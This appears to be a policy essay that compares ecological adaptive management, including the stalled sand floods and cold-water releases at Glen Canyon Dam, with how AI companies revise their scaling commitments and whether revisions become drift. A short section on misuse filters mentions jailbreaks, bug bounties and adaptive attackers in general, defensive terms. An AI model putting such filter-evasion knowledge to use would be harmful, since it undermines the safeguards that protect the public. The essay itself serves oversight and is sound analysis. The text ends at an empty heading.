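# Can AI Scaling Commitments Be Revised Without Eroding? Lessons from Adaptive Management

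## What adaptive management and scaling commitments are

Adaptive management is a way of managing a system that nobody fully understands. The manager acts, monitors the result and adjusts the action, with learning as a stated aim from the start. Ecologists developed it in the 1970s for fisheries, forests and rivers, and public agencies have since written it into many plans. A scaling commitment is an AI developer's published promise to apply specified safeguards, or to hold back, once its models reach specified capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had published theirs by December 2025.

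Adaptive management and AI scaling commitments both involve rules made with limited knowledge. A dam operator does not know how fish will respond to a new pattern of flow, and an AI company does not know at what point a model becomes able to help someone build a weapon. So both write rules that they expect to change as evidence comes in. That is sensible, but they could also change a rule just because it has become expensive to follow.

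### Where adaptive management came from

The early work on adaptive management was a reaction against the environmental impact statement, the long list of possible effects that American planners write before a large project. They made the forecast once, at the start, and the project then tended to continue regardless of how things turned out. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), a short report from the Austrian research institute where much of this work took place, describes how engineers diverted the Santee River, in the eastern United States, into Charleston Harbor. The diversion failed to improve the flushing of silt, and it created a stagnant layer of salt water that trapped the silt and raised dredging costs. But the project also generated electricity for customers, which made it politically impractical to return the river to its old course.

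C. S. Holling, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, ran workshops in which scientists, managers and policy officials worked together to build rough computer models of a forest or a fishery. Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, recall that the word "adaptive" came to Holling over Managua, as he flew home from one of these workshops. Holling (1978), in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, turned the practice into a method in which monitoring and adjustment continue after the decision.

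Holling's colleague Carl Walters supplied much of the mathematics and the bluntest argument for learning through management itself. In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, Walters (1986) plotted how many sockeye salmon spawned in Canada's Fraser River against how many of their offspring fishermen could harvest four years later. Within the range of spawners that managers had allowed, the harvestable number rose roughly in a straight line. Beyond that range, the line might keep climbing for a while or bend over, and the records fitted either curve. The obvious test was to let more fish spawn. Some biologists objected that fishermen would lose catch at once, and that basic research could settle the matter without disturbing anyone. Walters replied that some limiting factors, such as disease on crowded spawning grounds, appear only when more fish spawn, so decades of careful study at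 the old numbers could leave the question open.

Kai Lee, a social scientist who had tried to use adaptive management as a decision-maker, added politics to the discussion of the approach. In *Compass and gyroscope* (1993), he examined its successes and failures in the Columbia River Basin in the Pacific Northwest.

### The cycle

*Adaptive Management* (Williams, Szaro and Shapiro, 2009), a guide for the US Department of the Interior, divides the process into nine steps. The five most important are to set a goal, write down competing models of how the system works, act, monitor, and adjust.

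In *Adaptive Management*, Williams and Brown (2013) describe a working example at the Harris Dam on the Tallapoosa River in Alabama. The dam produces hydropower, and the river holds 57 native species of fish, five of which live nowhere else. A board of regional and local interests agreed on partly conflicting goals for power, wildlife and boating. It then listed the operator's possible actions, including four daily patterns of flow and four possible "spawning windows", periods of steady water in which fish might breed. The models represented different hypotheses about how much fish depend on flow and how well their young survive in those windows. The parties negotiated a first set of releases, and they update their understanding every year with new monitoring data.

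The models distinguish this from ordinary record-keeping. Each one yields a prediction before the water is released, so the result can count as evidence for one model and against another. An operator who only counted fish would have no clear idea how to use the count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models start out equally credible, each with a weight of 0.5. Under the first, steady water matters a great deal, and the chance of many young fish after a steady spring is 0.6. Under the second, it hardly matters, and the chance is 0.2. If many young fish appear, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the first model a new weight of (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.75. The operator can then rely more on that model when planning next year's releases.

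Williams and Brown also distinguish two loops. In the inner loop, managers learn about the river and change the flows. In the outer loop, they reconsider the goals, the permitted actions, the models, and what to measure. The outer loop runs more slowly, and it should, because a manager who could rewrite the goal whenever results were poor would never record a failure.

### Acting in order to learn

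A dam operator can follow this cycle passively or actively. A passive operator picks the model that best fits past data, sets flows as though it were true, and learns from the results. An active operator considers several models and chooses flows partly to test them, such as by keeping flows steady one spring and varying them the next, even if one of those springs yields less electricity or fewer fish.

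Whether planning is passive or active can determine whether anyone learns from it. Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, discuss a 1985 plan to release water into Everglades National Park in Florida, where wading birds had declined drastically. The plan restored roughly the natural rhythm of flow, on the single hypothesis that the birds needed it. But some of the birds might have moved north to the Carolinas, or they might have depended on shallow marshes at the edge of the system, mostly outside the area the plan affected. If either was true, the birds would fail to recover, and monitoring inside the area would not show why. Active planning would have started by setting out the rival explanations, and might have led to quite different releases and to monitoring over a different area.

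Walters and Holling use a fish stock to show how a manager can weigh what an experiment might teach against the catch given up to run it. Holding the stock at its present size has a long-run value of 1.0, whether or not that size is best. Letting the stock grow is worth 0.5 if the present size was already best, because the forgone catch brings no benefit, and 2.0 if a larger stock is more productive. If *p* is the probability that the present size is best, the experiment has an expected value of 0.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which exceeds 1.0 whenever *p* is below two thirds. So a manager can believe that the current policy is probably right and still have good reason to test it. But if the manager discounts the future steeply enough, the 2.0 shrinks until the experiment is no longer worthwhile.

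Adaptive management has mostly been less ambitious in practice. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, judged that it had so far been more influential as an idea than as a practical means of learning about ecosystems. Ruhl and Fischman (2010), in *Adaptive Management in the Courts*, coined the term "a/m-lite" (adaptive management lite) for plans that promise later adjustment but lack the steps needed to learn.

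### How a scaling commitment works

A scaling commitment starts from a threat, most often that a model could help people make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. For each threat, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which it commits to more protection. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

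The company then runs evaluations, which test whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting close. Companies typically run them during training, before release and afterwards. They try to draw out everything the model can do, because a test run with too little effort can make a dangerous model look safe.

A model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards. Some protect its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy to obtain the whole model. Others limit what users can get from the model, for example by blocking certain requests. OpenAI's framework, as of late 2025, had two thresholds. A model that reached "High" needed safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reached "Critical" needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

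If the safeguards are not ready, the company halts deployment or development. This is the part that costs money, and fewer companies commit to it than to the other parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve had some safeguards on deployment, but nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause both if adequate protections were not in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the 2026 rewrite that removed the promise.

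Scaling commitments began as voluntary documents, and companies still largely decide what goes into them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the thresholds it must describe are the developer's own.

METR found that all twelve policies include a provision for updating them. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "a living document", and the current version (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July 2026, is the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, after its Astra model came near the critical threshold for cyberattacks. Revising the policies in this way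 doesn't break their terms. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, including key commitments, though readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to them.

If a scaling commitment is compared to the Harris Dam project, evaluations and safeguards belong to the inner loop, where the company tests its model and responds to the results as the commitment specifies in advance. Revising the commitment belongs to the outer loop. At the dam, a board with several conflicting interests has to agree on the set-up, whereas an AI company generally writes and revises its own commitment, and also tests and sells the model.

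The learning is also closer to the passive kind. A company makes one best estimate of where danger begins, acts on it and watches what happens. If nothing terrible happens, the threshold may have been right, the safeguards may have worked, or perhaps nobody tried to misuse the model. These explanations are as hard to distinguish as those for the missing birds in the Everglades.

### Justified revision and drift

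A hypothetical company has a commitment that covers biological weapons. It tests each model by asking volunteers with some undergraduate biology to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. If volunteers who use the model complete more than 40 percent of the steps, the company must strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model. Volunteers who use the newest model complete 48 percent. The company raises the threshold to 60 percent and releases the model with its existing safeguards.

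Suppose that a few months earlier an independent laboratory had run the same procedure with far more volunteers and had let them continue to the end. People who completed half of the steps never produced anything that worked. They failed at two late steps where the model was no help, and successes began to appear only among people who completed around 70 percent of the steps. In that case the old threshold was too low. Raising it would be a justified revision, which is a change to a commitment that new evidence about risk or safeguards would support even if no product depended on it.

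The company might instead raise the threshold to 60 without running the trial. Its stronger safeguards are four months late, a competitor released a similar model last week, and the staff reread the old threshold and decide that it was overcautious. They may be right, but they have learned nothing about the risk since setting it. This is drift, the loosening of a commitment, at once or in small steps, without evidence that the risk is lower than was thought. The company could also have drifted to 60 by way of 45, 50 and 55, with no single step large enough to draw objections.

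The published text changes from 40 to 60 in both cases, and motive doesn't distinguish them either. The company with a trial to support its revision may have acted only because a launch was waiting, but the revision is still justified because the evidence alone is enough to justify it. In the other case, the staff who drifted may have been sincere. The cases differ in their evidence, which an outsider can check only if the company publishes it.

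A harder case is a company that commissions new studies only when a threshold is about to restrict it. Each study may be done honestly, and each revision may meet the definition on its own. The commitment will still loosen over the years, because nobody looked for evidence that a threshold should be lower. Justified revisions can also tighten a commitment, so it is a reason for suspicion if a company's revisions have never tightened one.

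A ban on revision would not solve this, since it would hold a company to thresholds it knows are wrong, including ones that are too lax. If the company could revise its commitments however it liked, they would barely bind it. The question is which arrangements let a company make justified revisions while keeping it from gradually weakening its commitments.

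## How adaptive management became a way to postpone decisions

Most attempts at adaptive management have produced plans and models, but no experiment. Several researchers have counted the results, but they define success differently.

### What the surveys counted

*Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters 1997) reviews 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts that Walters had joined over two decades. Seven led to fairly large field experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases, the planners could not think of any practical experiment. Of the remaining sixteen, some had vanished without a visible product, and in the others planners were still refining their models.

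Ten years later, *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?* (Walters, 2007) applied much the same test to more than 100 cases, from endangered desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. In most of them, nobody ever ran an experimental programme.

Westgate and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, reviewed the scientific literature instead and found 1,336 articles, of which only 61 explicitly claimed to practice adaptive management. Those 61 described 54 separate projects, and published monitoring data supported just 13 of them. Even those 13 varied widely in whether they used a model, kept monitoring or compared alternative actions.

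The figure of 61 out of 1,336 is weak evidence of failure, since people can write about adaptive management without trying it. The 13 out of 54, about a quarter, is stronger evidence, but it may overstate the problem because an agency can monitor a river for years and never publish the data. Walters also counts strictly, treating "adaptive management" and "experimental management" as synonyms, so a manager who learned a good deal from passive monitoring would still count as a failure. Some of the experiments that never happened may also have been bad ideas.

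Even after any plausible correction to these numbers, though, adaptive management has not routinely succeeded. The main exception is how the United States sets duck hunting rules.

### Approval now, adjustment later

Many agencies kept the name "adaptive management" but dropped the parts that could force them to act. The plans that Ruhl and Fischman call "a/m-lite" don't specify what would count as a bad result or what the agency would do about one.

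Suppose a proposed dam would endanger a fish species. The permitting agency could refuse permission or demand an expensive redesign, but either choice would start a dispute. It could instead approve the dam and promise "appropriate measures" if the fish population declines, which postpones the dispute until the dam already has customers. American judges have rejected some such plans, but an agency that expects no lawsuit has little reason to write a stricter plan.

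Habitat conservation plans show why both sides may like the arrangement. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner who wants to build where a protected species lives can get a permit by agreeing to a plan that limits the harm. Since the 1990s, the government has also assured these landowners that it will not demand more land or money if circumstances change in unforeseen ways. The landowner gets certainty and the agency gets an agreement, but the agency gives up much of its power to adjust the plan. Alejandro Camacho, a legal scholar, argued in *Can Regulation Evolve?* (2007) that the agencies had done little of the monitoring and revision that were supposed to make the plans adaptive.

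### Why plans stall

An agency that does want to learn still has to pay for monitoring. Walters traced most of the failures in the 2007 survey to three institutional problems: a lack of resources for the extra monitoring that large experiments need, decision-makers' unwillingness to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead such demanding programmes. Eric Biber, another legal scholar, has argued that environmental monitoring is politically weak because it costs money every year while its value may take decades to appear. California's marine reserves are an example. As Walters recalled in a comment on *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, the law required an adaptive approach to the reserves, and many people took part in choosing their size and location, but there was little commitment to the monitoring that would show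 whether any of them worked.

Experiments also threaten people who use the resource. In the 1997 paper, Walters estimated that restoring seasonal floods on rivers such as the Colorado would cost several million dollars a year in lost power at each dam. Most of the benefit would come much later, because populations of fish and other vertebrates usually take at least a decade or two to respond fully. At a discount rate of 3 percent, $1 million in benefits twenty years from now is worth about $550,000 today, so an experiment can look like a poor investment even if it's likely to succeed.

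Walters replied that the users should compare this cost with what they might otherwise face. On the Hudson River, power plants draw in and kill fish larvae. An experiment that coordinated the plants' refuelling shutdowns would have cost several million dollars a year, whereas environmental groups wanted cooling towers costing up to $1 billion. If there was a 10 percent chance that a court or legislature would require the towers, the expected cost of resisting change was $100 million. The argument depends heavily on that 10 percent, and Walters admitted that a company has no simple, objective way to estimate it. At 1 percent, the expected cost is $10 million, about the same as a few years of experiments.

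Opposition comes from environmental interests as well as industry. Environmental groups in Australia bitterly opposed a plan to test the effects of fishing on the Great Barrier Reef. They wanted more reefs closed to fishing, and argued that computer models could show the effects of fishing. In the Everglades, some species have adapted well to the altered flow of water, so an experiment that restored the natural flow could harm them. Walters had come to see conflicts among environmental interests as a greater barrier than the conflict between ecology and power production.

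Scientists can also cause delay by studying a problem in more detail when only a test would settle it. In seven of Walters's 25 cases, the first rough model led to years of investment in baseline data and ever more complex simulation. One agency representative called the rough models "toy models" and expected "real models" to replace them. But more detail often can't help, because the historical data fit several explanations equally well, as they did for the Fraser River salmon. Lake trout in the Great Lakes collapsed when sea lampreys invaded, but fishing increased sharply at about the same time. A modeller can make either cause fit the record, and adding equations doesn't change that.

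Walters gave a good example of modelling that narrowed the choice, unlike the endless modelling exercises. Sturgeon in the Kootenai River stopped reproducing successfully after engineers built the Libby Dam upstream. According to the model, lost backwater habitat should have caused the failure many years earlier than it happened, and lost nutrients several years later. That left reduced summer flow as the explanation consistent with the record, and the finding may have saved the managers from paying for the wrong remedy.

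Finally, officials can gain from leaving a conflict unresolved. A decision about a river creates a loser who may sue or complain to a politician. While the study continues, each side can still hope to win, and the official has offended nobody. Holly Doremus, who writes on environmental law, has warned that agencies can put off politically difficult choices by promising to learn. The ecologists Craig Allen and Lance Gunderson list "action procrastination" among the ways adaptive management fails. Delay favors whoever benefits from the existing flow of water, because that flow continues in the meantime.

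### Glen Canyon Dam

The programme at Glen Canyon Dam got much further than most. The dam, completed in 1963, stands on the Colorado River in northern Arizona, upstream of the Grand Canyon. The federal Bureau of Reclamation, which operates it, began studying its effects downstream in 1982, and Congress required long-term monitoring in 1992. The bureau's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program* dates the first meeting of the programme's main advisory group to September 1997. The group, whose members include states, tribes, conservation groups and buyers of the dam's electricity, makes recommendations to the Secretary of the Interior, who decides.

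Much of the experimental work has been about sand. The river once carried huge amounts of it and built sandbars, which serve as campsites and shelter for wildlife. Wind also blows sand from the bars over archaeological sites, which helps preserve them. The dam traps most of the sand, and Topping, Grams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management*, put the remaining supply at less than 5 percent of the pre-dam amount. Much of what's left comes from the Paria River, a tributary that joins the Colorado below the dam, and settles on the riverbed. The scientists wanted to know whether short artificial floods could lift this sand onto the banks faster than the dam's ordinary releases washed it away.

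The first such flood took place in 1996. In 2002 the Interior Department specified how much new sand would trigger another, which would last two days in the January after the sand arrived. Enough sand arrived in autumn 2004. *Influence of Glen Canyon Dam Operations on Downstream Sand Resources* recounts that the 2002 plan would then have limited the dam's operation through December, a month of peak power demand, to keep the sand in place. Instead, the agencies prepared a new assessment and tested a hybrid approach.

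The flood that year enlarged sandbars in the upstream half of Marble Canyon, the first long stretch of the river below the Paria. Scientists suggested in 2006 that frequent short floods, each following a large input of sand, could extend those gains downstream, according to slides published by the Bureau of Reclamation (2026). The agencies adopted a protocol for regular floods in 2012, thirty years after the first studies.

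The protocol worked well for a while. Topping and colleagues found that from 2012 to 2016, the agencies ran a flood on four of the five occasions when there was enough sand, and the floods generally built up the sandbars more than ordinary operations eroded them. From 2017 to 2025, there was again enough sand on five occasions, but the agencies ran only two floods, and erosion generally exceeded rebuilding. The amount of sand on the riverbed was increasing in three of the five stretches of river, while the amount in the higher sandbars was decreasing in three of the five. As unused sand accumulates, the river carries more of it away, so not all of it remains for the next flood.

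Comparing the two periods doesn't isolate the effect of the floods, because drought also lowered the reservoir in the later one. But the floods enlarged sandbars at about 60 percent of the sites and caused net erosion at only about 10 percent. The agencies mostly stopped the floods even though they seemed to work, which also kept scientists from finding out how well regular floods work. Topping and colleagues concluded that "learning has been hampered".

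The Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2026) gives a slightly different count. It lists floods in 2016, 2018 and 2023, and four years with enough sand but no flood: 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025. On either count, the agencies have passed up most of their chances since 2017.

The agencies call the required amount of sand a "trigger", but reaching it does not require them to act, as a trigger in the full sense would. The dam's long-term plan, adopted in 2016, states a preference for a "responsive and flexible" approach over a prescriptive one. A 2024 revision improved the accounting by letting planners add up sand over a whole year. But under the text quoted in the Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2025), the planning team may recommend a flood in autumn, defer it to spring, or recommend no flood at all despite sufficient sand. If it recommends no flood, any sand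 that remains counts towards the following year.

The planners considered a flood in each of the next four seasons.

| Season | Flood under consideration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 40,400 cubic feet per second for 72 hours | Deferred |
| Spring 2025 | 41,900 for 60 hours | Declined, because of work on the dam and in the river |
| Autumn 2025 | 33,000 for 27 hours, after two generating units went out of service | Declined, largely because a lapse in government funding limited staff and monitoring |
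| Spring 2026 | 32,400 for 12 hours | Declined |

The proposed floods also got smaller. The last would have used less than a seventh as much water as the first, though Reclamation pointed out that such a small flood was also an opportunity to learn. Coyote Gulch's *Feds won’t flood the #GrandCanyon this spring* (2025), a blog's copy of a newspaper story, gives officials' reason for the spring 2025 refusal. In 2026 the planning team was divided, partly because low water was forecast. Walton's *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* (2026) reports that by that September the thresholds for environmental and recreational releases had been met and the Trump administration had decided against making the releases.

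### When the experiment works

Sand accumulates slowly, so waiting a year may seem harmless. The programme's other recent experiment addressed a more urgent problem. As the reservoir shrinks, its warm surface sinks towards the turbines, and smallmouth bass pass through them into the river. If the water below is warm enough, the bass breed, which endangers the humpback chub, a threatened native fish. In 2024 the agencies began releasing cold water from deep in the reservoir whenever the river averaged more than 15.5°C for three days in a row. This water bypasses the turbines, so it generates no power.

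The first year's releases cost $19 million. To limit the loss of power, Reclamation required the river to stay cool for only 45 miles below the dam in 2025, instead of 76, and the cost fell to $6.5 million. Monitoring found no young bass in either year. The agencies had some reason to expect that less cold water would be enough, because they had also opened a backwater where bass used to breed. Without that reason, a change made to save money could easily have been drift. The 2025 result supported their expectation, though one year of data isn't enough to separate the backwater's effect from the cold water's.

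The releases would have cost an estimated $24 million to $25 million in 2026, and most of the planning team still recommended them. The river passed the temperature limit and stayed above it for more than a month. In August Reclamation announced that it would not release the water because of "significant hydropower generation concerns", according to an Associated Press story published by Krystal 93, *Officials will not release cool water from a Colorado River reservoir* (2026). By then the river below the dam was at about 20.5°C. Reclamation said it would continue to remove bass by other means and advance "durable structural solutions". One candidate is a device that would let the dam draw water from different depths without losing power, but Reclamation can only appraise it until Congress authorises further work.

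The agencies chose electricity even though they had two years of good results and a clear temperature limit, and knew roughly what they were giving up. That may have been a defensible choice, with the reservoir 23 percent full after the worst snowpack on record. But it shows that when a rule doesn't specify what the evidence would require, decision-makers can decline to act on good evidence as freely as on poor evidence.

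### Difficulty or avoidance

Defenders of the agencies can point to real obstacles. Some experiments are too dangerous. To learn whether fishing or the environment causes the swings in Pacific halibut, managers would have to keep fishing hard while the stock declined, and Walters agreed that this would be a very costly and risky policy. Some populations also respond slowly, so ten years without an answer may be normal for this research. At Glen Canyon, the low reservoir restricted what operators could do, and forecasts in April 2026 showed it falling too low to generate power. Scientists would also have learned much less from a flood that nobody could monitor, as in autumn 2025.

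The programme is also short of money. Its budget fell by 15 percent in the 2026 fiscal year, and the president proposed another 4 percent cut for 2027, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's April *Technical Work Group (TWG) Meeting Summary* (2026), which was written by an AI system and carries a warning about errors. By June the members were choosing among field monitoring, work on endangered species and keeping expert staff. No plan at the expected level of cuts could fully meet even two of those priorities, according to another AI-written summary from the Bureau.

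Walters accepted that some objections of this kind are sound, but thought that most debates about cost and risk were "mainly excuses for delay in decision making". Agencies kept turning down his proposals, which may have affected his judgement. Still, there is evidence that could distinguish sound objections from excuses.

One way to tell whether an agency is reluctant to act is to see what it does when an obstacle goes away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary obstacles would block half of all opportunities for a flood, while a reluctant agency would find a reason to decline nine in ten. Three refusals in a row then have a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125, if the obstacles are ordinary, and 0.9³, or 0.729, if the agency is reluctant. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the probability of reluctance at 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85.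 But the calculation assumes that the obstacles are independent, and a long drought could prevent floods for several seasons in a row. A refusal in a wet year, with staff and money available, would be much stronger evidence of reluctance.

Legal force may determine which experiments happen more than cost does. In 2024 and 2025, the agencies spent $25.5 million on cold water and ran no floods. Reclamation estimated that a short flood in June 2026 would cost between $189,000 and $1.1 million, though the floods proposed for 2024 and 2025 were much longer and would have cost more. A likely reason for the agencies' choice is that the Endangered Species Act protects the chub, while the sandbars depend on the more general 1992 law. The members' budget advice also gave priority to endangered species when money ran short.

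Real scientific difficulty should also be visible in the plans. Researchers who can't yet answer a question can usually list the rival explanations, estimate how many years of data it would take to separate them, and drop some along the way, as the sturgeon modellers did. If a study has run for ten years without ruling out any explanation, either the question was badly chosen or nobody needed an answer. It also matters who bears the burden of waiting. Officials who protect the fish until the results are in, at some cost to the power company, are probably sincere about the uncertainty, but it's reasonable to be suspicious if they only ever cite it to justify carrying on as before.

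### Warning signs

None of the following signs proves bad faith, and a programme run honestly may show one or two of them for a while. They are also worth looking for in a scaling commitment, where carrying on as before usually means the company keeps training and selling models.

- The plan lists what staff will measure, but no level at which anything has to change.
- Reaching the level only starts a discussion, and the people in charge can decline to act without committing to a later date.
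- Nobody wrote down beforehand which result would count against the current policy.
- The models and studies become more detailed every year, but they exclude no explanation and bring no test closer.
- The activity continues at full scale while the monitoring budget shrinks, or monitoring never had its own budget.
- The reason for waiting changes from one year to the next and the decision stays the same.
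- The people who benefit from the delay also decide when the evidence is good enough.

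## Deciding what may be learned by trial

Some of the stalled projects were poor candidates for adaptive management from the start. Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai (2006), in *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, concluded that its problems may come less from the approach itself than from managers using it indiscriminately. Before setting any threshold, a company writing a scaling commitment must also decide which questions it can answer by releasing a model and watching what happens. It has to answer the others before release, because a mistake would be too serious or the evidence would arrive too late.

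### When a trial suits the problem

Gregory and colleagues list fifteen questions for managers about scale, uncertainty, costs and institutional support. The Interior Department guide by Williams and colleagues has a shorter list of nine, and a "no" to any of them suggests an approach other than adaptive management. Four conditions from these lists matter most for AI. The manager must be able to reverse a mistake and strongly influence the outcome. Monitoring must detect the effect in time for the next decision, and somebody must be free to act on it.

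Whether a decision is reversible can depend on the scale considered. A dam on a large river can be removed only once, so anything learned from removing it comes too late for that river. But if the watershed has many dams, the first removal can inform later ones. Williams and colleagues are wary of trials whose worst outcome is unacceptable, such as the extinction of a rare species, though they point out that doing nothing may be just as risky.

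An agency that manages a small area surrounded by private land may have too little influence over what happens there, because its neighbours' actions can outweigh its own. It might do better to hedge or to plan for several scenarios.

Whether something can be learned by trial often depends on how long the trial takes. Fertiliser affects tree seedlings within two or three years, and a forester can treat many similar plots and compare them. It's much harder to test how salmon below a dam respond to different flows. Gregory and colleagues estimated that testing three or four flow levels, each held for up to four years, would take 12 to 16 years, and that repeating the test would double that. Careless monitoring doesn't solve this problem, because imprecise data can support the wrong action.

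The agencies at Glen Canyon were free to act but chose not to. Gregory and colleagues recommend deciding before the trial which result should prompt a change and what the change would probably be.

Judges have applied similar criteria. The New Zealand Supreme Court (2014) considered whether a company could open new salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of coastal inlets, while the farms' effect on water quality remained uncertain. The court first asked whether there was enough evidence to expect that a trial would reduce the uncertainty and keep the remaining risk under control. It then looked for good baseline data, effective monitoring, thresholds that would trigger a remedy before the damage went too far, and a remedy that would work before the damage became irreversible. It accepted the approach for these farms, but noted that a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered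 species might rule out such a trial, while a larger risk of less serious harm might not.

### What a trial is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose a company has a model that would bring society $10 million in benefits a year, but has a 25 percent chance of enabling criminals to do $50 million of damage a year. One year of public use would show whether they can. The company could host the model on its own servers and withdraw it after a bad year, or it could publish the weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them.

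| Expected value, in millions of dollars | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| First year: 10 − 0.25 × 50 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Second year, if the model is harmless: 0.75 × 10 | +7.5 | +7.5 |
| Second year, if it is harmful | 0, because the company withdraws it | 0.25 × (10 − 50) = −10 |
| Total | +5 | −5 |

The expected damage is $12.5 million for the hosted model and $25 million for the published one. More generally, if *b* is the yearly benefit, *d* the yearly damage and *p* the chance that the model is harmful, hosting is worth (*b* − *pd*) + (1 − *p*)*b* and publishing is worth 2(*b* − *pd*). At these values of *b* and *d*, hosting is worthwhile if *p* is below one third, and publishing only if *p* is below one fifth.

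Both releases yield the same information after a year. For the hosted model, that information is worth $5 million, because the trial is worth $5 million with it, and without it the company could do no better than never release the model, which has a value of zero. For the published model, the information is worth nothing, however detailed the monitoring, because it can no longer change any decision.

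A reliable laboratory test before release would let the company release a harmless model for two years and never release a harmful one. That is worth 0.75 × $20 million, or $15 million, either way. For the published model, whose best alternative is no release, the test would be worth up to $15 million, but the same finding a year later would be worth nothing.

Hosting has limits too, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo the first year's damage. If that damage would exceed $70 million, the hosted trial also has a negative expected value. For harm on the scale of a pandemic, the company's ability to switch the model off afterwards hardly matters.

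Economists have used fuller versions of this calculation to reach opposite conclusions about AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed that only real use reveals harm, and that wider use reveals it sooner. If society can reverse course, early adoption is then generally better. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that evidence of danger arrives with time, however many industries use the technology, and that some industries could not switch back. Under those assumptions, gradual adoption is best, even for a risk-neutral planner. If the possible damage grows with the technology's capabilities, it can be best to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly.

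The disagreement is largely about whether anyone can detect a harm outside real use, which varies by harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, gives misinformation and disruption to education as harms that are hard to assess without deployment. Researchers can learn much more in a laboratory about whether a model helps a novice carry out a procedure.

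Acemoglu and Lensman also found that firms may adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose the company in the example collects the whole $10 million benefit but pays for only a fifth of any damage. The company then expects to gain 2 × (10 − 0.25 × 10), or $15 million, from publishing the weights, although society expects to lose $5 million.

### Misuse filters

A company can learn a lot about its misuse filters from small failures. It controls the filters, can change them quickly, and can arrange for most failures to be harmless. Anthropic uses bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, or ways past the filters. A trick that extracts a forbidden but harmless answer may well extract a dangerous one too, so the company can fix the weakness before anyone is hurt.

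The main difficulty is detecting failures. An attacker who finds a jailbreak has no reason to report it, so a month without reports could mean that the filters are working or that they are failing unnoticed. A company therefore has to search for failures as well as wait for them. For more capable models, Anthropic aims for its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty programme participants combined.

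Lessons about filters also go out of date, because a filter that held last year may fail against a new technique. Anthropic says that it cannot guarantee success against "continually adaptive attackers". Managing a river is different in this respect, because salmon do not deliberately look for ways to defeat the dam operator's schedule.

A company can reasonably keep improving its filters after release, but it shouldn't rely on public release to find out whether they work at all. Before then, it can attack the filters with harmless stand-in requests and then open the model to trusted users. How much it can leave to learn later depends on what the model could do if the filters failed.

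### Help for weapon makers

Releasing a model is a bad way to find out whether it gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Nobody can reverse such an event, and if none followed a release, that would be little evidence that the model gives no real help.

Gregory and colleagues describe a similar problem with wildfires. A manager can thin one part of a forest and burn the undergrowth in another, but only a wildfire will show which treatment works better. The fire might come halfway through the programme, fifty years later or never, and it might reach only some of the treated areas. They thought an experimental approach was unrealistic for such a problem, though managers could still write down their hypotheses and learn what they could over time.

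Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1 percent with a model that gives no serious help and 2 percent with one that does. If someone starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, a year without an attack lowers their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 50 percent to 49.5 percent. After ten years without an attack, the estimate is still about 45 percent, and by then the company will have replaced the model many times.

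Smaller signs can help a little. For instance, blocked requests show that people are interested in weapons, but not whether the model's answers would have been enough.

The company therefore has to rely on evidence gathered before release. It can run controlled trials in which volunteers attempt a harmless procedure with and without the model, and ask experts at which steps real weapon makers usually fail. These trials are also learning by acting, but failure in them does little harm. Because a stand-in procedure may be easier or harder than the real one, the company also needs to leave a margin by strengthening its safeguards before the tests show that the model has reached the dangerous level.

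Nobody knows how large the margin should be. Anthropic's early policy specified a sixfold buffer, but in October 2024 the company replaced it with a more general requirement to estimate how further development would affect a model's capabilities. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt any precise figure, but it does not justify a smaller margin.

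### AI research that speeds itself up

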